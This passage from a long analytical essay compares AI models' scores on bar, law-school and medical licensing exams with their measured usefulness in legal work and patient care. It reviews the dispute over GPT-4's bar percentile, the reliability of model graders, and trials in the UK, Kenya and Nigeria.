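The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. OpenAI gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers. The most likely source is a footnote in the first draft of the paper by Katz and colleagues, who had looked up the score in a percentile chart from Illinois.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, explained that the problem with the chart was that it covered the February 2019 exam. Most new graduates take the bar exam in July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 on the July one.

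The claim also changed as people repeated it. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, published in NCBE's own magazine, Oranje applied the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice part alone and was disappointed that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score.

Martínez worked out where the same score would place GPT-4 in other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
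| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from charts. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate how scores are distributed, assuming that they follow a normal curve. The calculation for the whole exam goes like this:

1. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice part. Examiners scale the written marks to have about the same average, so the mean total is 2 × 143.8 = 287.6.
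2. The standard deviation is (x − μ) / z, where x is New York's pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard normal curve that matches the share of candidates who fail. It comes to about 34.
3. A score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 34 = 0.31 standard deviations above the mean, and 62% of first-time candidates score lower.
4. About 30% of them score below 270 and fail in most states. Without them, the share scoring below GPT-4 is (0.62 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.46.

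With less rounding, this matches the 45th percentile in the body of the paper. The abstract gives the 48th, which one of the paper's tables lists for a score of 300.

These estimates depend a good deal on the standard deviation, which Martínez calculated by combining a national mean with one state's pass rate. Katz and colleagues write that roughly one in five candidates fails at the first attempt. If that were the share falling below New York's pass mark of 266, the standard deviation would be about 26, and GPT-4 would be at the 66th percentile of first-time candidates and the 55th of those who passed. GPT-4 would reach the 90th percentile of first-time candidates only if the standard deviation were about 8, which is implausible because fewer than one in 200 would then fail.

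The 15th percentile for written work is probably somewhat too low, because Martínez assumed that everyone with a written score under 135 had failed and removed them. Someone with 130 on the written parts and 145 on the multiple choice has 275 points and passes in every state that uses the exam. Including such people would raise GPT-4's rank, though the rank would still be low.

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism and stood by the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the figure conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason accounts for repeat test-takers. The July chart is also from before the pandemic, and on multiple choice alone GPT-4 was at the 86th percentile in July and the 79th among first-time candidates. Both sides agreed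 that any conversion from score to percentile is uncertain while NCBE does not publish the score distributions. The main text of the final paper, published in 2024, gives the score and the pass marks but no percentile for the whole exam.

Even a correctly calculated percentile changes as the candidates change. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that the average multiple-choice score was 140.7 in July 2026, down from 142.4 a year earlier. The same GPT-4 score would therefore rank a little higher against the 2026 candidates than against the 2025 candidates. Candidates also have little reason to study for more than a pass, so beating them by 20 points is less impressive than it would be on the LSAT, where a higher score can get someone into a better law school.

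### Who marked the essays

Martínez also checked the score by running the multiple-choice part fifty more times. GPT-4 got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. The "temperature" setting, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, made no significant difference, but the prompt did. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply told to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions with explained answers. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this part, so the choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of norm group.

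Nobody has repeated the essay marking in the same way, and there is more reason to doubt it. Official graders work from a detailed guide to each question. They train beforehand and practise on 30 anonymous essays until they agree on what each mark means. For GPT-4, two of the paper's authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, discussed each answer and settled on a mark. They compared the answers with good examples published by Maryland, whose marks only the state's board knows. The two graders knew they were reading a machine's work, but they tried to be strict, and other lawyers they asked to look at a sample gave marks as high or higher.

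The model also had help that no human candidate can expect. Katz and colleagues had noticed that it wrote fuller answers when given one sub-question at a time, so they split up the essay questions and tidied the wording. They did much the same with the performance test.

GPT-4's written scores of 84 and 56 are 4.2/6 of the 120 and 80 points available. In a real exam, examiners rescale the written marks to match the spread of the multiple-choice scores, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how everyone else wrote that day. GPT-4's answers could have earned more or less than their combined 140 points.

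None of this casts much doubt on the pass, because the written score would have to be 28 points too high before GPT-4 dropped below 270. A smaller error would still matter for the ranking. Martínez calculates that if the true score were nine points lower, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. GPT-4 did so badly on the other essay exams in OpenAI's table that its written score seems more likely to be too high than too low.

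### Law exams since GPT-4

Later models have done much better on law exams, most clearly at the University of Maryland, where professors have been giving their finals to AI models and grading the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo would have got grades from B+ down to D. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that in spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 got three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. The professors could explain two of the weaker grades. In administrative law, o3 had not seen the Supreme Court decision that overruled *Chevron*, one of the subject's central cases. In secured transactions, they had forgotten to give it part of the instructions.

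A year later they tried again with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, at its highest reasoning effort. It got two A+s, five grades of A or A-minus, and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors saw a possible plateau, though they acknowledged that eight exams are a small sample. I think the grading scale explains at least part of it. An A+ is the top grade, and a model that already gets three of them has little room to show improvement. Testers call a test *saturated* when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The LSAT is already saturated. GPT-4 got 163 out of 180, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports the first documented perfect score by a model. When the researchers removed the reasoning that models generate before answering, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on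 logical reasoning questions.

Outside the United States, models have done much better on objective exams than on written ones. In India, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human candidates' scores on all four objective exams in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), including two for appointing judges in Delhi. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models reached the admission threshold on the written part of Taiwan's bar exam, but that none did on the harder exam for judges and prosecutors. However, other models marked those answers, and the researchers left out a Chinese essay that human candidates have to write.

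The cleanest test of written work is from Thailand. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 42 law students a mock exam with three essay questions and added answers from eight models. Trained bar examiners had written the questions for this exam, so no model could have seen them, and the examiners did not know that any of the candidates were machines. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30, where 15 is a conventional pass. That put them within the range of the students' scores. The models varied widely and some were small, so the average is a poor guide to how well the best one did. But the new questions and blind grading remove two of the main doubts about GPT-4's essays, and the results are more modest than GPT-4's.

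### When a model does the marking

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a model do it instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a model can mark. The researchers gave three models the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. They saw the questions only on exam day and kept to the candidates' time limits, but their software could search statutes and past rulings, which human candidates could not do.

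On the 50-question knowledge test, GPT-4.1 got 74% and Bielik, a small Polish model, got 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet got 40%, because limits on how fast the team could query the model left it with answers to only 30 questions, of which 20 were right. The models then had to write a judgment in a fictional case. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, with no fundamental errors allowed. The official examiners marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, working from the same criteria and a correct legal analysis:

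| Model | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners on use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o on use of law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The judgments cited articles that do not exist, named the wrong kind of panel, and in one case solved a problem that was not in the facts. As a grader, GPT-4o missed nearly all of these errors. It separated the best and worst answers by only 5 points, while the examiners separated them by 29. Its marks for style and language were within a point of the examiners' for the two larger models. The examiners admitted that the judgments had at first looked convincing to them too, which suggests that GPT-4o was misled by text that had the form of a good judgment.

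This covered only one case and three answers, and GPT-4o was already an old model. Newer models grade better in some settings. The ABA Journal describes a study in which six law professors compared GPT-5's marks with human marks on real finals from leading American law schools. With a detailed rubric, the correlation with the professor's marks reached 0.93. That is high, but correlation reflects only the order and spacing of the marks. A grader that gave every paper 30 points more than the professor did would have a perfect correlation and pass people who should fail.

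Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models and three examiners mark the same 15 answers. All 29 agreed closely on ten of them. On the other five, the official rules did not settle how to mark an answer that reached the correct conclusion but left out the decisive section of the statute. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Most of the models scored them as the majority did, and none reproduced the third examiner's stricter reading. As a result, a panel of three leading models agreed with one another far more than the examiners did, at 0.77 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A researcher who saw only those figures might conclude that the models were the more reliable graders, even though they had missed a reading that a qualified examiner held.

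So I would put more weight on the Thai and Polish marks than on the Taiwanese ones, and treat any essay score from a machine grader as provisional until experts have marked a sample.

### What happens in legal work

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz tested directly whether GPT-4 helps with legal work. They randomly assigned 60 law students to complete realistic tasks, such as drafting a contract, with or without the model. Graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students considerably faster on every task but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Where it did improve quality, the weakest students gained most.

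A 90th-percentile bar score would have been a poor guide to this result, because a student with help from someone better than nine out of ten candidates should hand in clearly better work. The corrected figures fit the result fairly well, since a helper who is about average overall and below average at writing should help weak students more than strong ones. The speed gains are harder to connect with the exam because nobody scored GPT-4 on how quickly it finished.

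Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), with newer tools. Law students did six tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with a legal research product called Vincent AI, or without AI. This time both tools improved quality. Productivity, which combines quality and speed, rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Exam results and usefulness therefore both improved from GPT-4 to the reasoning models, as they should if exams measure something real. But two trials with different tasks can't establish much of a trend, and the participants were students, with no client and no opposing side. Using o1-preview also led to some invented material in the students' work, while those using Vincent AI, which looks up real sources, invented about as much as students without AI. Exam scores would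 not have revealed this difference between the tools.

Tests of models working alone show where exam scores mislead. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, still uses 608 bar questions as a benchmark, but it also includes a task closer to a lawyer's routine. The model must decide whether a cited passage directly supports, indirectly supports or contradicts a point in a judicial opinion. GPT-4 scored 0.41 out of 1, where guessing gets about 0.3. The line between direct and indirect support is blurry, so a score near 1 would be unrealistic. Still, few people who had seen GPT-4's bar exam score of 297 would have expected it to do so little better than chance at something lawyers do whenever they check a brief. In *LexRubric* (2026), most of the strong models among the 18 tested scored higher on judicial exam questions than on requests for legal advice.

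How the work is scored also matters. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on Harvey's own set of legal tasks and got a perfect score on 43% of them (Artificial Lawyer, *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +*, 2026). Harvey has an interest in good results, but the 43% figure is the more useful one for a law firm. A bar exam candidate passes with 270 points out of 400 and never has to find the mistakes. A firm that uses the model has to find the errors in the other 57% of tasks, without knowing in advance which tasks those are.

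Exam results can also understate what a model can do. GPT-4.1, which failed the Polish judgment with 37 out of 100, did much better on a more routine part of the same job. Karp and colleagues had it read 101 case descriptions and extract what an official needs to decide whether an appeal is valid, such as the filing date, the fee and who had joined the case. Its accuracy averaged over 98%. Some of these items were trivial, and the researchers still wanted a person to review the output, but they expected large time savings.

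Invented citations have damaged AI's reputation among lawyers more than any other failure. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. By late 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of such cases from courts around the world, and Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* notes that large, elite firms have also faced sanctions over AI errors. Specialised tools reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. A preregistered study cited by Karp and colleagues found false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of answers from the main legal publishers' research products.

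Court records can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI and check properly. But they reveal a risk that the bar exam was unlikely to detect, because half of the marks come from multiple-choice questions and the examiners provide the sources for the performance test. Katz and colleagues warned in their paper that GPT-4 might invent sources, and recommended keeping a person in charge of the work.

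## Medical licensing exams and the care of patients

Medicine offers better evidence than law on how well exam scores predict a model's usefulness in practice. Researchers have given models that pass medical exams to members of the public and to health workers, then recorded what the users decided and, in Kenya, how the health workers' patients fared. An exam tests a model's medical knowledge. A high score can also suggest that people who consult the model will gain that knowledge and that patients will do better as a result, but the exam doesn't test either.

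### From a bare pass to 97%

ChatGPT reached the pass mark of the United States Medical Licensing Examination within months of its release in November 2022, and GPT-4 beat the mark by more than 20 points in 2023. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) recounts these results and cites a review of 45 studies from 17 countries, in which GPT-4 averaged 81% and GPT-3.5 averaged 58%.

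GPT-4 did much worse on questions with images than on text questions. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* (2023), it got 86.8% on the 182 text questions of Spain's 2022 exam for entry to specialist training. Of the 23 questions with images, it got six right in English and three in Spanish. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about six right.

Two years later, the strongest models answered nearly every question correctly. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models released in 2025 on questions from the 2019 and 2025 editions of Japan's national exam. GPT-4o had scored 89.2% on the exam in the team's earlier work. The study classed questions as "hard" if fewer than 70% of medical students had answered them correctly, according to a Japanese preparatory school.

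| Model | All 793 questions | Text only | With images | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| Grok-4 | 95.6% | 97.1% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

The overall differences between the four models are small enough to be due to chance, so the exam is saturated. The remaining mistakes included mixing up left and right on X-rays and CT scans, selecting extra options, and misjudging what to do first in complicated cases.

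The choice of years also allowed a check for contamination. The Japanese health ministry published the 2025 questions on 28 April 2025, after the training cutoff of all four models. None of the models did significantly worse on the 2025 paper than on the 2019 one, which had been public for years. This is better evidence against contamination than anyone had for GPT-4's exam table, and it makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation of the scores. But medical exams often test the same points again, so the models may still have been helped by older questions.

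### "None of the other answers"

A model can choose the right option without working through the case, for instance because the wording of the symptoms usually appears near the name of one disease. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used collection of licensing exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

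Six models answered both versions, with a prompt that told them to reason step by step. All six did worse on the altered questions. The paper's results table and its running text disagree about three of the models, so both sets of figures are given here, in percentage points:

| Model | Drop according to the table | Drop according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 16.2 |
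| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both. They take the drop as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns.

However, the altered question is a somewhat different task. A candidate has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, including any that a cautious doctor might think harmless, whereas the original only required finding the best option. Students would probably lose marks too, but none took the altered test, so nobody knows how much of the drop is specific to models.

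DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to generate long working before it answers, and one of the four models without that training each got 63 of the 68 original questions right. On the altered questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and the other model got 40, a difference that could not be seen from their original exam scores. With only 68 questions, the individual figures are rough (DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be from 3 to 19 percentage points). But the two reasoning models lost least, and developers have since made such training standard, so the weakness may be smaller in current models.

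### Hard for candidates, easy for models

García-Hidalgo and colleagues studied which questions models get wrong in the January 2026 round of four Spanish exams, which rank graduates in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy for places in specialist training. They gave the 839 questions to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 set-ups. GPT-5.2 had the top score, 94.8%. On the medical exam it missed one of 203 questions, while the average candidate scored 65.3%.

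For 828 of the questions, the researchers could compare the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of set-ups that did. The two rankings of difficulty had a correlation of 0.40. Li and colleagues found an even lower correlation for American medical questions, partly because of a ceiling effect. The Spanish exams have the same problem, since 81% of the questions were answered correctly by all 12 set-ups.

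García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore calculated what the correlation would be if models were simply stronger candidates. They assumed that each question has a single difficulty, the same for everyone, and that models have a fixed advantage over people:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = ln(h / (1 − h)) + Δ

Here *h* is the share of people who answer a question correctly, *m* is a model's chance of doing so, and Δ is the advantage. The formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. With a factor of 20, chosen here only for illustration, it gives:

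| Candidates who answer correctly | Their odds | Model's odds | Model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 99% |

Such a model would get most questions right and miss mostly those that people also miss. The researchers set Δ so that the simulated models had the same average score as the real ones, and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, with a range of 0.59 to 0.66, so the ceiling effect alone does not explain a correlation as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted that every set-up would correctly answer about 51 of the questions that fewer than half the candidates got right, but the actual number was 147.

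So the models differed from very good human candidates. Some things that make a question hard for a Spanish graduate, perhaps a rarely taught fact, made little difference to the models. Such a mismatch would violate measurement invariance, but the researchers could not test for that formally because they had no data on individual candidates.

The result does not show that the models lack a doctor's understanding. Nearly all of the mismatch was in their favour, and every question that 80% of candidates got right was also answered correctly by at least half the set-ups. The simulation also predicts this pattern, so the pattern is not evidence of a difference in kind. A single shared difficulty might fit the data better under assumptions other than a fixed advantage. The 12 set-ups also came from only four models, run once each, and related models tend to fail together. These limits make the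 machine ranking coarse and can lower the correlation.

The models' errors looked similar to those of human candidates. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the wrong option most popular with candidates 64% of the time, about what one would expect from how tempting people found each wrong option. The researchers also found no clear sign that the models' scores depended on crude cues such as option length, although always picking the longest option gets 34.6% on these exams, compared with 25% from guessing.

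### The questions doctors ask

Exam questions come with all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. Doctors at work write their own questions, and many put them to specialised products that search the medical literature. In June 2026 Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores:

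| System | Licensing exam questions | Open-ended health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT | above 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude | above 89.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

The general models also outperformed the specialised tools on the third test, which used queries from practising physicians. heise's *Medicine* notes that vendors promote the specialised tools as optimised for clinical use, so a buyer might well have expected the opposite result.

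Exam scores correctly predicted that the general models would do better on the other two tests. The Spanish results also support this, with OpenEvidence scoring 82.6% on the medical exam. But the exam was a poor guide to the size of the difference. OpenEvidence trailed Gemini by about 8 points on exam questions and by 17 in conversations. Gemini led on the exam but came well behind GPT in the conversations, so anyone using the exam to choose among the three leaders would have been misled.

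Clinical paperwork is further removed from the exam. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a benchmark of 87 tasks in nine languages, from triage to billing, built from real clinical data. Researchers tested 95 models on it, and even the strongest were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical documentation.

All these tests score what a model writes. They leave open what the reader does with it.

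### A sudden headache at the cinema

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), ran the most direct test of whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who consult it. The team, mostly at the University of Oxford, registered its plan for the human experiment in advance. The experiment went as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they all agreed on the best course of action. There were five choices: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance.
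2. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario could point to. The researchers combined their lists.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Control participants could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's own.
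4. Participants worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema with friends. The doctors' intended diagnosis was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Like all the scenarios, it included details about the patient's life that were unrelated to the illness.

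When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models and asked the same two questions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group had a search engine instead of a chatbot that could pass a medical exam. They did no worse than the chatbot users at choosing an action and significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, those odds would put the control group at about 47%.

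The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances to be right. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. The gap there was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3, which scored 48.8% alone. Even with all the facts and no user involved, the models gave the right advice about where to seek care in only 56.3% of cases.

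### Where the information was lost

During these conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. About 26 percentage points of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred before the model suggested a relevant condition, and at least another 34 occurred between the model's suggestion and the user's final answer.

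The first loss came largely from what people typed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, so the model's replies covered little else.

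Two people with the cinema scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the two messages as nearly identical. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, and a licensing exam question would have included that detail.

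Models made plainer mistakes too. One recommended that a user call an incomplete American phone number and also "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line.

The second loss came when participants chose among the model's suggestions, which required the medical judgment they had gone to the model for. The models' replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

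### The same diseases on the exam

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions could have predicted these results. They found 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions on the doctors' lists, from six for the tinnitus scenario to 40 each for pneumonia and anaemia. Each model answered the questions for each scenario, and the researchers compared the resulting 30 exam scores with the 30 results from people using the same model on the same illness.

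Exam scores were higher than users' accuracy in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. This is unsurprising, since a multiple-choice question is easier than a conversation. More importantly, exam scores and user accuracy were largely uncorrelated, so a hospital could not have used the exam to find out which illnesses the chatbot would help with. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

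The comparison used only six questions, which is too few to measure a model's knowledge of tinnitus, and the resulting noise can hide correlations. It also covered only three models, so it can't establish whether models with much higher exam scores help people more.

Simulated patients also did not predict how well real people would do. In 300 further conversations, GPT-4o played the patient from the same scenarios, with instructions to use lay language and not to draw on medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far better than real people did, presumably because a model playing a patient still passes on the symptoms that matter. Across scenarios, their results on naming conditions had no relationship to those of real people.

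The participants were paid volunteers imagining an illness. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. A model that interviews users the way a doctor does could recover much of the first loss, and one that commits to a clear recommendation could reduce the second. Bean and colleagues thought newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but considered it unclear whether users would benefit. Their study shows how large the gap between benchmark performance and benefit to users can be, but researchers would need new measurements to know its size for current models.

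### Health workers in Nairobi and Kano

Medical training should reduce both losses, because a clinician knows which symptoms to report and can recognise bad advice, but it does not eliminate them. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The largest study in working clinics is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). It tested AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built into its electronic medical records. GPT-4o checked the notes as the clinician wrote them and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a serious problem that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each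 of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. The treatment figures imply that clinicians made a treatment error in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and about 48% with it, so the gain was useful but errors remained common.

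OpenAI paid for the study, recruited the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed gains of 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. These were larger than the gains in the physicians' ratings, which is another reason to be careful with machine graders.

The tool's success depended on more than the model's ability. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many of the problems unresolved as clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Penda then coached the clinicians, showed them how they compared with colleagues and got respected staff to promote the tool, and its effect on errors grew. Penda also chose a faster model over more capable but slower reasoning models, because clinicians are reluctant to change a treatment they have already explained to a patient.

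All of these error rates depend on physicians reading notes afterwards. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested that method at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician on site examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

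The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after getting the feedback, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had met the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of useless tests rose by about a quarter.

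For 59 of the patients, academic physicians also compared the two versions, using only the written records. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised ones. In the treating physicians' ratings of the same patients, the drop was less than 4 points, which could again be due to chance. One possible explanation is that the model improved the notes more than the care. Another is that the academics were right, since much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and more highly trained doctors may have given more weight to harm years away. The 59 cases were also not typical, because the researchers had picked them for their serious errors or large changes.

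Laboratory tests provided an objective check. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The workers did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The two losses from the Oxford experiment also occurred here, but were smaller. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. When the researchers gave the model the physician's notes on symptoms instead of the health worker's, its advice improved, but this closed little of the gap between health worker and physician. Part of the problem was therefore what the health worker had noticed and written down, and the rest was the advice itself, at least when judged by what a local physician would do.

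The Nigerian result is a reason to trust the Kenyan figure of 16% somewhat less, because that figure also came from people reading notes. It doesn't overturn the Kenyan result, since the countries, staff and tools differ, and Penda spent months adapting its system.

### What happened to the patients

Korom and colleagues also used data from Penda's routine follow-up calls. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients had answered the call.

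Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this up with a randomized trial in 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

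Reviewers again preferred the records from the AI group. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

Those raw percentages, which make the tool look slightly harmful, are misleading because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the control group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, which would be a benefit. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a worthwhile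 improvement to a slight worsening. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The effect may have been so small partly because clinicians often set good advice aside. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. A model with a higher exam score would not have changed much in those cases, because the advice was usually sound already.

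There was also little room for outcomes to improve, because about 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure. That is expected in clinics that mostly see infections and other everyday complaints, many of which clear up even after a poor prescription. Better decisions about high blood pressure or diabetes would take years to show up in patients' health, and the trial followed each patient for only two weeks. It found no sign that the tool caused harm, though it was too small to detect rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission or death.

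## University entrance exams: the SAT and the University of Tokyo

The medical trials had to follow patients to learn how well a model's exam score predicted its usefulness in practice. Universities can check their entrance exams more easily because every student they admit gets grades, and they have compared exam scores with those grades for decades.

### What the SAT forecasts

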